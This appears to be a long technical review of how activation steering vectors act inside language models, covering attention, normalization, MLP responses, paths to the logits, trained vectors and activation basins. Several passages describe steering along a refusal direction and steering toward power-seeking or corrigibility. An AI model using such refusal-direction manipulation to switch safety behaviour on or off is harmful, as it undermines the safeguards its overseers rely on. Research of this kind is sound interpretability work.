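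The vector was added to only one token, normally the last in the prompt. Because only that token's key changes, the vector can change how much attention the token receives relative to the others. The injected information can reach later tokens only through attention, because it isn't added to their own residual streams. Refusal steering instead adds the vector directly to every token. Freezing the attention weights and values separately would show which of them detection depends on.

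### When the attention weights have to change

The graph and refusal experiments suggest that attention weights matter more when the desired output varies between prompts. The value term α W_O W_V v always points in the same direction, so it can push any reply towards an apology, but it cannot supply the name of the next node, which depends on the graph. Some head must attend to the entry containing that name, and if it attends to a different entry without steering, steering has to change its attention weights.

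Changing the attention weights alone can be enough to steer some general behaviours. Query steering, which changes only these weights, made models more power-seeking and more corrigible. The freezing experiments show that steering refusal mostly doesn't require such changes when the steering vector can also reach the values and MLP layers.

These studies also use different kinds of intervention, so the task may not explain everything. When the same vector is added at every position, part of its effect on attention cancels out. This doesn't happen when a map changes each token differently or when a vector is added at only one position. A better comparison would be to add one fixed vector at every position to make a model quote the second sentence of its prompt, then freeze the attention weights. If the model could no longer find the sentence, the task would matter even with the same kind of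 intervention.

Freezing the attention weights could also show whether redirected attention causes the side effects of residual-stream steering. Cheng and colleagues found that refusal steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and Luo and colleagues found that contrastive activation addition severely reduced mathematical ability. If freezing the attention weights restored these abilities while preserving the steered behaviour, much of the damage would come from changes in attention that the steering does not need.

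## Normalization, MLP layers and the path to the output

Apart from the attention heads, refusal steering acted mainly through the MLP layers and directly on the final output. On both routes, the steered activation first passes through normalization, which also changes the parts of the activation unrelated to the steering vector.

### Normalization shrinks everything else

The shrinking that weakens attention scores affects the input to every sublayer. The table shows the shrink factor for steering vectors orthogonal to an activation *h* of length 10. For a steering vector of length 10, the factor is 10/√(10² + 10²) = 0.71.

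| Length of the added vector | Size of the original content after normalization |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.32 |

In general, the factor is |h| / |h + αv|, so it also depends on the angle between the two vectors. If *h* and αv both have length 10 and their cosine is 0.5, the sum has length 17.3 and the factor is 0.58. If their cosine is −0.5, the sum has length 10 and the factor is 1, so nothing shrinks. Pushing a token further in a direction it already points therefore weakens its other content more than pushing it back does.

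Normalization changes only the copy that a sublayer reads, so *h* keeps its full size in the residual stream. The stream usually grows as more layers write to it, so the same steering vector shrinks the rest of the normalized copy less in later layers. For example, when the rest of the stream has length 30, adding an orthogonal vector of length 10 leaves that content at 95% of the size it would otherwise have after normalization.

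### How an MLP neuron responds to a constant push

If we ignore normalization, a steering vector changes a neuron's input by the same amount on every token, but the change in output depends on the original input. If a ReLU neuron's input is −2, adding 1 leaves its output at 0, while adding 3 raises it to 1.

| Input without steering | Output change after a push of 1 | Output change after a push of 3 |
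|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The MLP layer thus turns a constant push into a response that depends on the token, even if the attention weights stay the same.

The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in most steering studies have gated MLP layers, where a neuron multiplies two readings of the token. Its output is φ(g)·u, where *g* and *u* are dot products with the token's vector and φ is a smooth relative of ReLU. For a small push, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives the change in output as approximately

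φ′(g)·u·Δg + φ(g)·Δu,

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The first term can have either sign. If *u* is 2 on one token and −2 on another, the same increase in *g* raises the neuron's output on the first token and lowers it on the second.

The formula is accurate only for small pushes. Suppose φ is a plain ReLU, *g* = 1 and *u* = 2, so the output is 2. If steering adds 0.1 to *g* and 0.2 to *u*, the formula gives a change of 0.4, while the true change is 1.1 · 2.2 − 2 = 0.42. If the push is ten times as large, the formula gives 4, while the true change is 2 · 4 − 2 = 6. The error grows a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2, because the terms the formula omits grow with the square of the push.

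Little research has traced which individual neurons respond to a vector added to the residual stream. The closest work tends to intervene on neurons directly. For instance, *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) also starts from contrasting examples, but it changes only one coordinate of one MLP layer. Such an experiment can show how much changing that coordinate affects the output, but not which neurons an ordinary steering vector would activate.

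### Direct and indirect paths to the logits

For a small steering strength, the change in the logits is approximately αJv, where *J* is the Jacobian from the steered activation to the logits. Its structure shows which routes the vector takes. Each later layer passes on the shift it receives and adds its own response, so it multiplies a small shift by I + B. Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *B* is the Jacobian of what the layer writes. With two layers left,

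J = U(I + B₂)(I + B₁) = U(I + B₁ + B₂ + B₂B₁),

where *U* combines the final normalization and the unembedding. The term *I* is the direct path, on which the vector reaches the output unchanged. *B₁* and *B₂* are the paths through one layer, and *B₂B₁* is the path through both. With 16 layers left there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such paths, without counting those that attention opens from one token to another.

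Suppose v = (1, 0). The first layer responds to the first coordinate by writing half of it into the second, and the next layer responds to the second coordinate by adding twice its value. The total shift is

(1, 0) + (0, 0.5) + (0, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1.5).

If the unembedding vector of "sorry" is (0, 1), the logit lens gives *v* a score of 0 for this word, but steering raises the word's logit by 1.5.

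*CoRect* (2026) applies the same chain of derivatives backwards. It multiplies a token's unembedding vector by the transposed Jacobian to get the direction at an earlier layer that raises the token's logit fastest. In the example, this direction is (1.5, 3), and its dot product with *v* is again 1.5.

The first-order formula fails for strong steering, but an exact expression also separates the two kinds of path. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits as

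W_U N(h + αv + R(α)),

where *h* is the activation at the steered layer and R(α) is everything that later layers write in the steered run. Each sublayer receives a normalized input, so R(α) stays below some fixed size however large α becomes, while αv keeps growing. If R(α) can have a length of at most 200 and *v* has length 10, the later layers can easily outweigh the direct term at α = 2, when it has length 20. At α = 200 its length is 2,000. In the limit, the logits approach W_U N(v), which doesn't depend on the prompt.

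Taimeskhanov and his co-authors checked this with difference-in-means vectors for 12 concepts in eleven models. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens included "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics, and "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine. The models' error in predicting ordinary text also levelled off under very strong steering, as expected once the output no longer depends on the input. The direct path therefore determines the output by itself only at strengths that make a model useless, while at ordinary strengths the output also depends on how the later layers process the vector.

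### Which pushes change the output

The Jacobian varies between prompts, so the same vector can have a large effect on one prompt and almost none on another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split this effect into three factors. They measure a concept by the total probability *P* of the tokens that express it. If *r* is 1 for these tokens and 0 for all others, then for a small push

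change in P ≈ α · σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv).

The two standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

- **Capacity**, σ(Jv), is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. Raising every logit by the same amount has zero capacity, because the softmax cancels it.
- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)). It is highest when the concept has a probability of one half and close to zero when the concept is very unlikely or already almost certain.
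- **Alignment**, corr(r, Jv), is high if the tokens that gain are the ones that express the concept, and negative if those tokens lose.

Suppose a push with α = 1 raises the logits of the concept's tokens by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. If *P* = 0.2, capacity and responsiveness are both 0.4 and alignment is 1, so *P* rises by about 0.16. If *P* = 0.001, the same push raises *P* by only about 0.001.

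Shafran and Geva tested the account on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using linear probes and difference-in-means vectors. At a typical activation, the output was sensitive mainly to an effective 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. These directions changed with the context. Difference-in-means vectors had 90% more capacity than random directions and 26% more than linear probes.

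This offers another reason accurate probes often steer poorly, since later layers may hardly respond to part of a probe's direction. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to 128 high-capacity directions, median steering scores improved by 17% in Llama and by 118% in Gemma. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes often steered about as well as the mean difference.

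Responsiveness limited steering even when the vector was strong. As long as the text stayed mostly fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% before steering. Random directions showed the same pattern, so the limit seems to come from the context rather than the choice of vector.

One of their examples shows the difference between capacity and alignment. The prompt is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the vector is a mean difference for "green". A push at the final token has more than three times the capacity of a push at an earlier one, but its alignment is only 0.14. At the earlier word "green", alignment is 0.88, and the estimated effect on the final prediction is 3.2 times as large as at the final token.

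They then used difference-in-means vectors to steer the models on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases with high and low values of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, steering could make the concept less likely.

The best direction for a concept also differed widely between contexts. For most models, the best directions in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in late layers. A fixed steering vector may still work, because it doesn't have to be the best direction in any context. If many directions of equal length have pairwise cosines of 0.2, their average has a cosine of about √0.2 = 0.45 with each. Averaging over many examples can therefore keep a shared component that is weak in any one context.

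### Training one vector for each layer

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors for their effect on the output, using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and then traced how the vectors act. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, an automatic checker marks them, and training adjusts the vector to make better-than-average answers more likely. The model's weights stay frozen. They trained a separate vector for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 32 layers of the instruction-tuned Llama3.1-8B, and added it at every token.

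The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, with answers sampled at random from the model's probabilities.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
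| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Some of the gain comes from making the output less random. With greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, the unsteered Qwen scores 24.8 and the unsteered Llama 21.5. This matters most for Llama, whose sampled score with the second-to-last vector is below its unsteered greedy score.

In Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 (counting from 0) scored only about 21, compared with 35.5 at layer 22 and 38.2 at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues trained more vectors at points between the MLP layers of layers 24 and 25. A vector added just after layer 25's first normalization recovered most of the lost performance, so they attribute the drop to the normalization step. It is unclear why normalization limits these vectors. A vector added at layer 24 also stays in the residual stream and could in principle have the same effect after layer 25, but training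 did not find one that did.

### The last-layer vector promotes an opening word

A vector added at the last layer has no later layers to act through, so it can only change the logits directly. Apart from the effect of the final normalization, it changes them in the same way at every position. In Qwen, the logit lens showed that the last-layer vector was closest to the token "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. On 1,000 problems, the largest increases in probability were also for "To", almost entirely at the first token of the answer.

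A constant push can have such a local effect because "To" is already a plausible way to begin an answer. Suppose the vector raises the logit of "To" by 3, which multiplies its odds by about 20. A 5% chance at the start of the answer then rises to 51%, while a 0.01% chance in the middle of a sentence rises only to 0.2%. In Shafran and Geva's terms, the word is responsive at the first position and hardly anywhere else.

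To test whether the opening word caused the improvement, Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. Much of that gain therefore came from a better first word rather than a learned reasoning skill, since the unsteered model produced better answers once it was given that word.

In Llama, the equivalent word was "Step", but the match was weaker, and no token's cosine similarity exceeded 0.12. Prompts ending in "Step" also improved accuracy. They beat the last-layer vector under greedy decoding, where the vector had raised the score by only 0.1 points, possibly because the vector, unlike the prefix, also disturbs every later token. Vectors trained on a second dataset promoted the same two words.

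In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness near the output in five other models from the Qwen family. They trained steering vectors to imitate versions of the models trained with reinforcement learning. The vectors worked well in early and middle layers but poorly in late ones, although training the weights of those late layers still worked. The training signal was about as strong in late layers as in early ones, so a weak signal does not explain the difference.

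They then let the strength of the late vectors depend on the token. In the simplest version, the model adds b·σ(a·h), with trained vectors *a* and *b* and a nonlinear function σ, which is the same form as a single MLP neuron. This change improved performance at all four late layers they tested, whereas a control with as many parameters but a constant strength did not. The result supports the idea that vectors in earlier layers benefit from the nonlinear layers after them, which make a fixed vector's effect depend on the context.

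### The second-to-last vector works through the MLP

A vector added at the second-to-last layer passes through only one more layer, so Sinii and colleagues added it at different points within that layer to see which parts its effect depended on. When they added it only after the MLP, it could affect the logits directly but not through the layer. In both models, it then performed about as well as a last-layer vector.

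Adding the steering vector after attention but before the MLP preserved more than half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. The MLP therefore contributed much of the improvement beyond the direct effect.

In Qwen, attention supplied the rest through the values of a single head. Injecting the vector into that head's values closed the remaining gap, while injecting it into any head's queries or keys had little effect. The head adds the same vector regardless of which tokens it attends to, so this amounts to adding another fixed vector just before the MLP. A new vector trained at that point scored 38.8, no worse than the original's 36.9.

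The vector also affected words after the first. In one example it made "calculations" more likely in place of "solution", and it favoured line breaks and Python comment markers. Sinii and colleagues suggest that such tokens may keep the model from ending its answer too early.

The route is less clear in Llama. No single head closed the gap, so the effect may depend on several heads together. A new vector trained at a point after the last attention layer scored 19.9, compared with 20.1 for the original. A vector can therefore do about as well without that layer, though the original may still act through it.

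### How the shift changes from layer to layer

A steering vector added at an early layer might become, as it passes through the network, the vector that training finds at a later layer. Sinii and colleagues tested this by subtracting the unsteered activations from the steered ones at each layer. They compared the resulting shift on each token with the average shift and with the vector trained at that layer. If later layers responded to the steering vector in the same linear way on every token, every token would have the same shift, and its cosine similarity with the average shift would always be 1.

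For the vector added at layer 0 of Qwen, the results were:

| Layer | Cosine with the average shift | Cosine with that layer's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 23 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 27 (last) | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The shifts become less similar as they pass through the network, but they keep a common direction. A cosine of 0.33 is still far above what random vectors would have in a stream with thousands of dimensions. The shifts have little in common with the vectors that training finds at later layers.

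The shifts become more alike again at the output. For any two vectors added before the last layer, the average final shifts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Vectors added at different depths thus produce similar final shifts, even though their intermediate shifts differ. The last-layer vector, which has no nonlinear layers after it, produces a different final shift, with a cosine similarity of about 0.21 to the others. In Llama, the shifts were most scattered in the middle layers and also became more alike towards the end.

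Different directions can have the same effect, so low cosine similarity does not prove that the mechanisms differ. Sinii and colleagues therefore trained two more vectors at each of layers 14 and 15, requiring all three vectors at a layer to be mutually orthogonal. Neither new vector matched the original, and accuracy fell with each additional vector. They take this as support for separate mechanisms at different layers.

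That argument is not conclusive, because Cai and colleagues obtained the opposite result. On a set of science questions, their first set of vectors reached 67.5% accuracy, and the eighth set, orthogonal to the previous seven at every steered layer, still reached 62.0%. They steered several layers at once and trained by imitation, which may have made alternatives easier to find. The orthogonality condition also applies to each layer separately, so a vector at one layer can produce a shift along a direction that is forbidden only at another.

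### Trained vectors and difference-in-means vectors

Some of these findings follow from the architecture and hold for any fixed vector. These include the direct path to the logits and the fact that MLP neurons respond differently on different tokens. The experiments of Shafran and Geva and of Cheng and colleagues, which used difference-in-means vectors, are consistent with this.

Other findings may be specific to reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training rewards anything that raises the score, including a good first word. A mean difference contains whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, so whether a last-layer mean difference also acts mostly on the first token depends on where those examples differ.

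The low similarity between vectors at different layers is also less likely to carry over. The activation after a layer is the activation before it plus what the layer wrote, and the same must be true of the averages:

v_next = v + (mean difference in what the layer wrote).

Each difference-in-means vector therefore contains the one from the layer before, unless the layer cancels it. Trained vectors aren't linked across layers in this way. But even adding a difference-in-means vector at one layer may not produce the differences that ordinary text produces at later layers, because steering moves activations to values where those layers may respond differently.

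### Transfer between related models

Finally, Sinii and colleagues took vectors trained at all layers together and moved them between models with the same dimensions and number of layers. The table shows average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks for three 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

| Steered model | No vectors | Vectors from Qwen2.5-7B | Vectors from the Instruct version | Vectors from the Math version |
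|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 42.8 |

Vectors from the Math version of Qwen gave the base model 74% of the improvement that its own vectors did, while the base model's vectors gave the Math version 32%. Vectors from the base Llama3.1-8B gave its Instruct version 74% of the improvement from its own vectors, compared with 28% in the other direction. The percentages can mislead for the Instruct version of Qwen, since its own vectors improved it by only 3 points. The loss from the Math vectors was a third of that gain, or about 1 point.

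Sinii and colleagues transferred steering vectors between related models and concluded that further training largely preserves the directions behind better mathematical performance. The vectors transferred too unevenly to show this for all the models, and the transfer may have a simpler explanation. Related models have similar unembedding matrices, so a vector that promotes the opening word "To" in one should promote it in another. The transferred vectors acted at every layer, so the test can't show whether they worked through shared computations in the middle of the network or a shared preference for certain opening words.

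## Why small pushes fade and large ones switch the behaviour

As the steering strength rises, a model's behaviour usually changes little at first, then switches over a fairly narrow range of strengths. At high strengths, the text deteriorates. Part of the switch comes from the softmax, which turns a steady change in the logits into an S-shaped change in probability. Later layers may also weaken small pushes and amplify larger ones, so the activations also change abruptly.

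### How probabilities respond to rising strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues isolated the effect of the softmax with a simplified model that has no layers after the steered activation. Each concept in it is a separate set of tokens, and the model has learned the probabilities of its training text perfectly. Adding αv then changes the logit of token *z* by αM(z), apart from a constant that all tokens share. M(z) is the average log-probability of *z* in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. It follows that

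d log P(z) / dα = M(z) − M̄(α),

where M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities at strength α. A token gains probability as long as its M is above this average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average rises and eventually overtakes all but the highest.

Three tokens are enough to show the pattern:

| Strength α | "algebra" (M = 2) | "number" (M = 1) | "the" (M = 0) |
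|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

The logit of "algebra" rises at a constant rate, but most of its gain in probability comes between α = 1 and α = 3. The probability of "number" rises at first and then falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens belonging to the target concept peak at higher strengths than other tokens. This suggests a "sweet spot" where the concept is already likely but the model still has many words to choose from. The sweet spot depends on the context, so the same strength can be too low for one prompt and too high for another.

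Averages over many prompts look smoother than the response to any one of them. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, the share of replies with a clarifying question rose gradually with the steering strength, but the model could still have switched abruptly on each request, at a strength that differed between requests.

An S-curve in probability is weak evidence about what the intermediate layers do, especially since it would also appear if each equal increase in steering strength shifted the log-odds of the model's beliefs by the same amount. Researchers have to measure activations before the softmax to learn what those layers do.

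### Plateaus around ordinary activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, rotated the last token's activation towards a random direction early in the smallest GPT-2 model, keeping its length fixed. They measured the effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. For activations from real text, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, whereas it rose immediately for random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They call the flat part an activation plateau.

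Adding a steering vector also rotates an activation. If the two are orthogonal, then

tan θ = |αv| / |h|,

so a vector half as long as the activation rotates it by 27 degrees, and one 84% as long rotates it by 40. Steering can have an effect well before that, because a steering vector isn't a random direction.

Heimersheim and Mendel explain the plateaus by superposition. Overlapping features interfere with one another, so a network that computes with them needs some way to suppress small errors. A real activation may have around 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. A random push changes many features slightly, and if each has to pass a threshold before later components respond, most of the push has no effect. A push concentrated on a few features passes their thresholds at a smaller size.

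Pushes along the difference between two real activations ended the plateau sooner than pushes in random directions. Heimersheim later added that much of this gap may come from the choice of random baseline, and the post includes a caveat that its results may have trivial explanations.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations in a straight line between pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word. After the first layer, they replaced the last token's activation A with A + t(B − A), where B is the corresponding activation from the other prompt and *t* runs from 0 to 1. They then measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its original value. For dissimilar prompts in a small Qwen2 model, this distance stayed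 nearly constant as *t* increased, then jumped and levelled off. For similar prompts, such as ones ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it grew almost in proportion to *t*.

Activation space appears to contain stable regions, within which the output changes little. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the output jumped as the activation was moved from one prompt's value to the other's. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while in randomly initialized models the output changed almost linearly. There was typically only one jump between two dissimilar prompts, although hundreds or thousands of MLP gates changed sign along the way, so a stable region is much larger than the pieces into which individual neurons divide the space.

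The softmax can't cause these jumps, because Janiak and colleagues measured activations before it. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced them to the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large. When they fixed all MLP outputs at their averages over the path, the plateaus disappeared. Fixing the attention outputs had little effect, perhaps partly because only the last token's activation varied and the heads read mostly from unchanged tokens. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm. The plateaus were flatter and the jump sharper when more layers separated the change from the measurement.

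A one-dimensional example shows how repeating the same function at every layer can sharpen a response. Let *x* be the position between prompt A at 0 and prompt B at 1, and let every layer turn *x* into 3x² − 2x³.

| Initial push | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

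Although each layer bends the line only slightly, pushes of less than 0.5 fade towards 0 and larger ones grow towards 1. The value 0.5 is the boundary between the basins of attraction around 0 and 1.

In a real model, a flat curve is less conclusive because Janiak and colleagues divide each distance by the distance between the two endpoints. If crossing the boundary changes the final activation by 50 units, a push that keeps its original length of 1 also looks flat. A flat curve may therefore mean that the later layers cancelled the push, or only that they didn't amplify it.

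### Plateaus end sooner along steering directions

If the network responds specially to certain features, a push along one feature should end the plateau sooner than a push of the same length split between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, using difference-in-means vectors for concepts such as wealth, gender, natural languages and programming languages. They rotated activations at layer 2 and recorded the angle at which the effect on a late layer passed a threshold.

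Let *x* and *y* be the sizes of the push along two orthogonal directions, each divided by the size that ends the plateau on its own. They fitted the boundary of the plateau with

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If only the total length of the push matters, the boundary is a circle and *p* = 2. If each direction has its own threshold and the directions don't interact, *p* is large and the boundary is close to a square. The median *p* was 2.30 for pairs of concept vectors and about 2.0 for random directions, for differences between random activations, and for the directions of greatest variation. For concept vectors, *p* was above 2 in all six models, including Gemma-2-9B, which belongs to a family that Janiak and colleagues had reported as an exception to their findings.

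The effect is consistent but small. To have the same effect as a pure push, an even mixture of two directions has to be longer by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is only about 5% longer for *p* = 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect vectors lower the estimate of *p*. In a toy network with known features, the true directions gave *p* between 3 and 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6.

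Plateaus could also reflect a general robustness that the network learned in training, or a tendency to return activations to the region where ordinary ones lie. Early tests suggest that a high *p* isn't enough to identify a feature, since some directions with high values did not behave like features.

### Mapping basins with circles

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped activation space in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For an activation *x* and a unit vector *u* orthogonal to it, they trace the circle

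γ(θ) = x cos θ + |x| u sin θ

and pass every point on it through one or more layers *f*. The result is a closed curve f(γ(θ)), and its speed is the length of its derivative with respect to θ. Suppose that one degree of rotation moves the output by 1 unit near *x* but by 4 units elsewhere. The layers have then compressed the neighbourhood of *x* relative to the other part of the circle. Finlayson and colleagues call a stretch of low speed between two peaks a velocity basin.

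They chose circles because all activations on a circle have the same length. Activations far along a straight line are very long, and a layer that normalizes its input adds nearly the same vector to all of them.

To find out what is special about activations from real text, they compared them with three kinds of synthetic activation:

- **Norm-matched:** random directions with realistic lengths.
- **Shuffled:** each coordinate comes from a randomly chosen real activation.
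- **Gaussian:** random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

One difference was in how the layers changed the length of an activation. Real activations grew moderately and lay in a region of low growth surrounded by much higher growth. Norm-matched activations lay outside this region. Shuffled and Gaussian ones lay inside it, but they shrank at many layers because the layer added a vector pointing against them. At the best layer of each model, growth alone separated real from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. At the last layer, this separation was close to chance in Llama and Qwen.

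As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers. But similar growth doesn't show that a synthetic activation has come to represent anything sensible.

Real activations differed from synthetic ones in the speed between two activations, not in the speed near a single one. To measure this, the researchers passed a circle through two activations and followed it through several layers. Between two real activations, the speed usually rose to a peak, which they call a velocity barrier. Two shuffled or Gaussian activations usually shared a basin. On a fresh sample of 128 pairs, barrier height separated real from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic activation. The layers thus keep real activations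 apart from one another, but not random vectors with similar statistics.

In the one-dimensional example, all points in a basin converge, but a barrier on the circle is not enough to establish that nearby activations do the same. Low speed means only that the layers stretch one part of the circle less than its surroundings, so two nearby activations could still drift apart slowly.

In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues also removed the preceding text, keeping only the marker that begins a sequence, to isolate the MLP layers. They consider these layers the main source of the effect, as do Shinkle and Heimersheim. The length profiles looked similar with the full text. But refusal steering acts largely through the values that heads copy from earlier tokens, and a map made without those tokens omits this pathway.

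### Steering from one basin to another

In this account, steering fails when the push is too small to move the activation out of its current basin and works when it carries the activation into another one. Finlayson and colleagues looked for such a pair of basins along the refusal direction of Llama 3 8B Instruct, computed as a difference-in-means vector. They mapped every token of a helpful answer to "Why is the sky blue?" and of a refusal to explain how to poison someone. The tokens of the helpful answer lay in one basin, and many had a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. The tokens of the refusal showed the reverse pattern.

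They then asked the model about the sky again and steered only the first token position of the reply, moving its activation to the point of lowest speed in the refusal basin. The model refused, and most later tokens lay in the refusal basin without being steered. Arditi and colleagues had steered every token, but this result shows that a stronger push at one position can also cause a refusal.

This result doesn't show that the basin itself keeps the model refusing. Once the reply has begun as a refusal, the text alone makes further refusal likely, and an unsteered model reading the same words might produce the same maps. Finlayson and colleagues illustrate the result with one harmless request and don't report how often it holds for others. They also don't compare their push with one that stops just before the boundary, which would show whether crossing the boundary matters or only the length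 of the push.

Language steering allows a larger test, because a single token is usually enough to tell whether the model is writing Chinese. Finlayson and colleagues computed an English-to-Chinese direction at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B by subtracting the average activation on English Wikipedia from the average on Chinese Wikipedia. Activations from English, Chinese and Greek text lay in three separate basins, and the English basin was the largest. Along the English-to-Chinese direction, activations in one basin led to English tokens, and activations in the next led to Chinese tokens.

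If steering works by moving activations into the Chinese basin, the best strength for each token should be the one that moves its activation there. The adaptive method therefore moves each activation along the steering direction to the point of lowest speed, up to a maximum strength. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, which often means the output is already Chinese, the method leaves the activation unchanged. In fewer than 0.5% of cases there is no other basin, and the method uses a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 other tokens.

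The table gives the most likely next token for 10,000 English tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. The last row shows the best possible strength for each token.

| Choice of strength | Not Chinese (Wikipedia) | Not Chinese (web) | Chinese (Wikipedia) | Chinese (web) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
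| Fixed, tuned | 11.2% | 8.2% | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 10.6% | 6.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible | 4.4% | 3.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% |

On the web pages, the adaptive method removed about 37% of the gap between the tuned fixed strength and the best possible strength, measured by non-Chinese tokens. On Wikipedia, where the fixed strength had been tuned, the method removed 9%. The geometry therefore contains some information about how far to push each token, and this information is more useful on text that wasn't used for tuning.

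This experiment is evidence that basins predict a good steering strength. Finlayson and colleagues take it as evidence for a stronger claim, that basins play an active part in the computation, and call their earlier experiments "largely observational". But tokens differ in how far they already lie along the steering direction, so any rule that adjusts for this might beat a fixed strength. A useful comparison would move each activation to the average Chinese value along the vector, without using speed. The experiment also varies only where activations land, not the basins themselves. A more direct test of the basins' causal role would be to freeze the MLP responses that create the plateaus and check whether steering then acts gradually.

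### Why strong steering damages the text

Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work by Stickland and co-workers (2024), in which strong steering sometimes harmed performance about as much as halving the computation used in pretraining. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured such damage separately from the intended change. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the concept and one with its opposite, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. From the probabilities P₊ and P₋ of the two answers they computed

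preference = log (P₊ / P₋) and

utility = log [(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)].

Suppose steering changes the probabilities of the positive and negative answers from 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.009 and 0.001. Preference rises from 1.1 to 2.2 because the positive answer is now nine times as likely as the negative one, instead of three times. Utility falls from −3.2 to −4.6 because the two answers together are less likely.

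Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, for psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AXBENCH. Preference first changed in proportion to the steering strength, then nonlinearly, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions before levelling off.

Preference had no initial plateau, unlike the final activation, but differences in method may explain this. Xu and colleagues steered near the middle of the network, leaving fewer layers to sharpen the response, and they used vectors chosen for the concept they measured. Averaging over prompts would also smooth out jumps that occur at different strengths for different prompts. The log-odds between two answers can also change steadily while the final activation hardly moves.

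The utility measure counts every answer outside the pair as a failure, so a steered model would lose utility for writing a different but good review, just as it would for writing gibberish. Part of the measured decline may therefore come from changes in wording.

To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues assume that ordinary activations lie near a manifold, a lower-dimensional surface on which the rest of the network works reliably. Moving along a straight line eventually leaves this surface, a problem that some researchers try to avoid by steering along curved paths. They model the remaining reliability, or validity, as

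D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−k),

where α₀ is the strength at which the line meets the manifold, and *L* and *k* determine how quickly validity decays. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three. The curves are then

preference = (aα + b) · D(α) + c and utility = b′ · D(α) + c′.

The strength α appears in the utility formula only through D, because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector has almost no component along a direction for utility.

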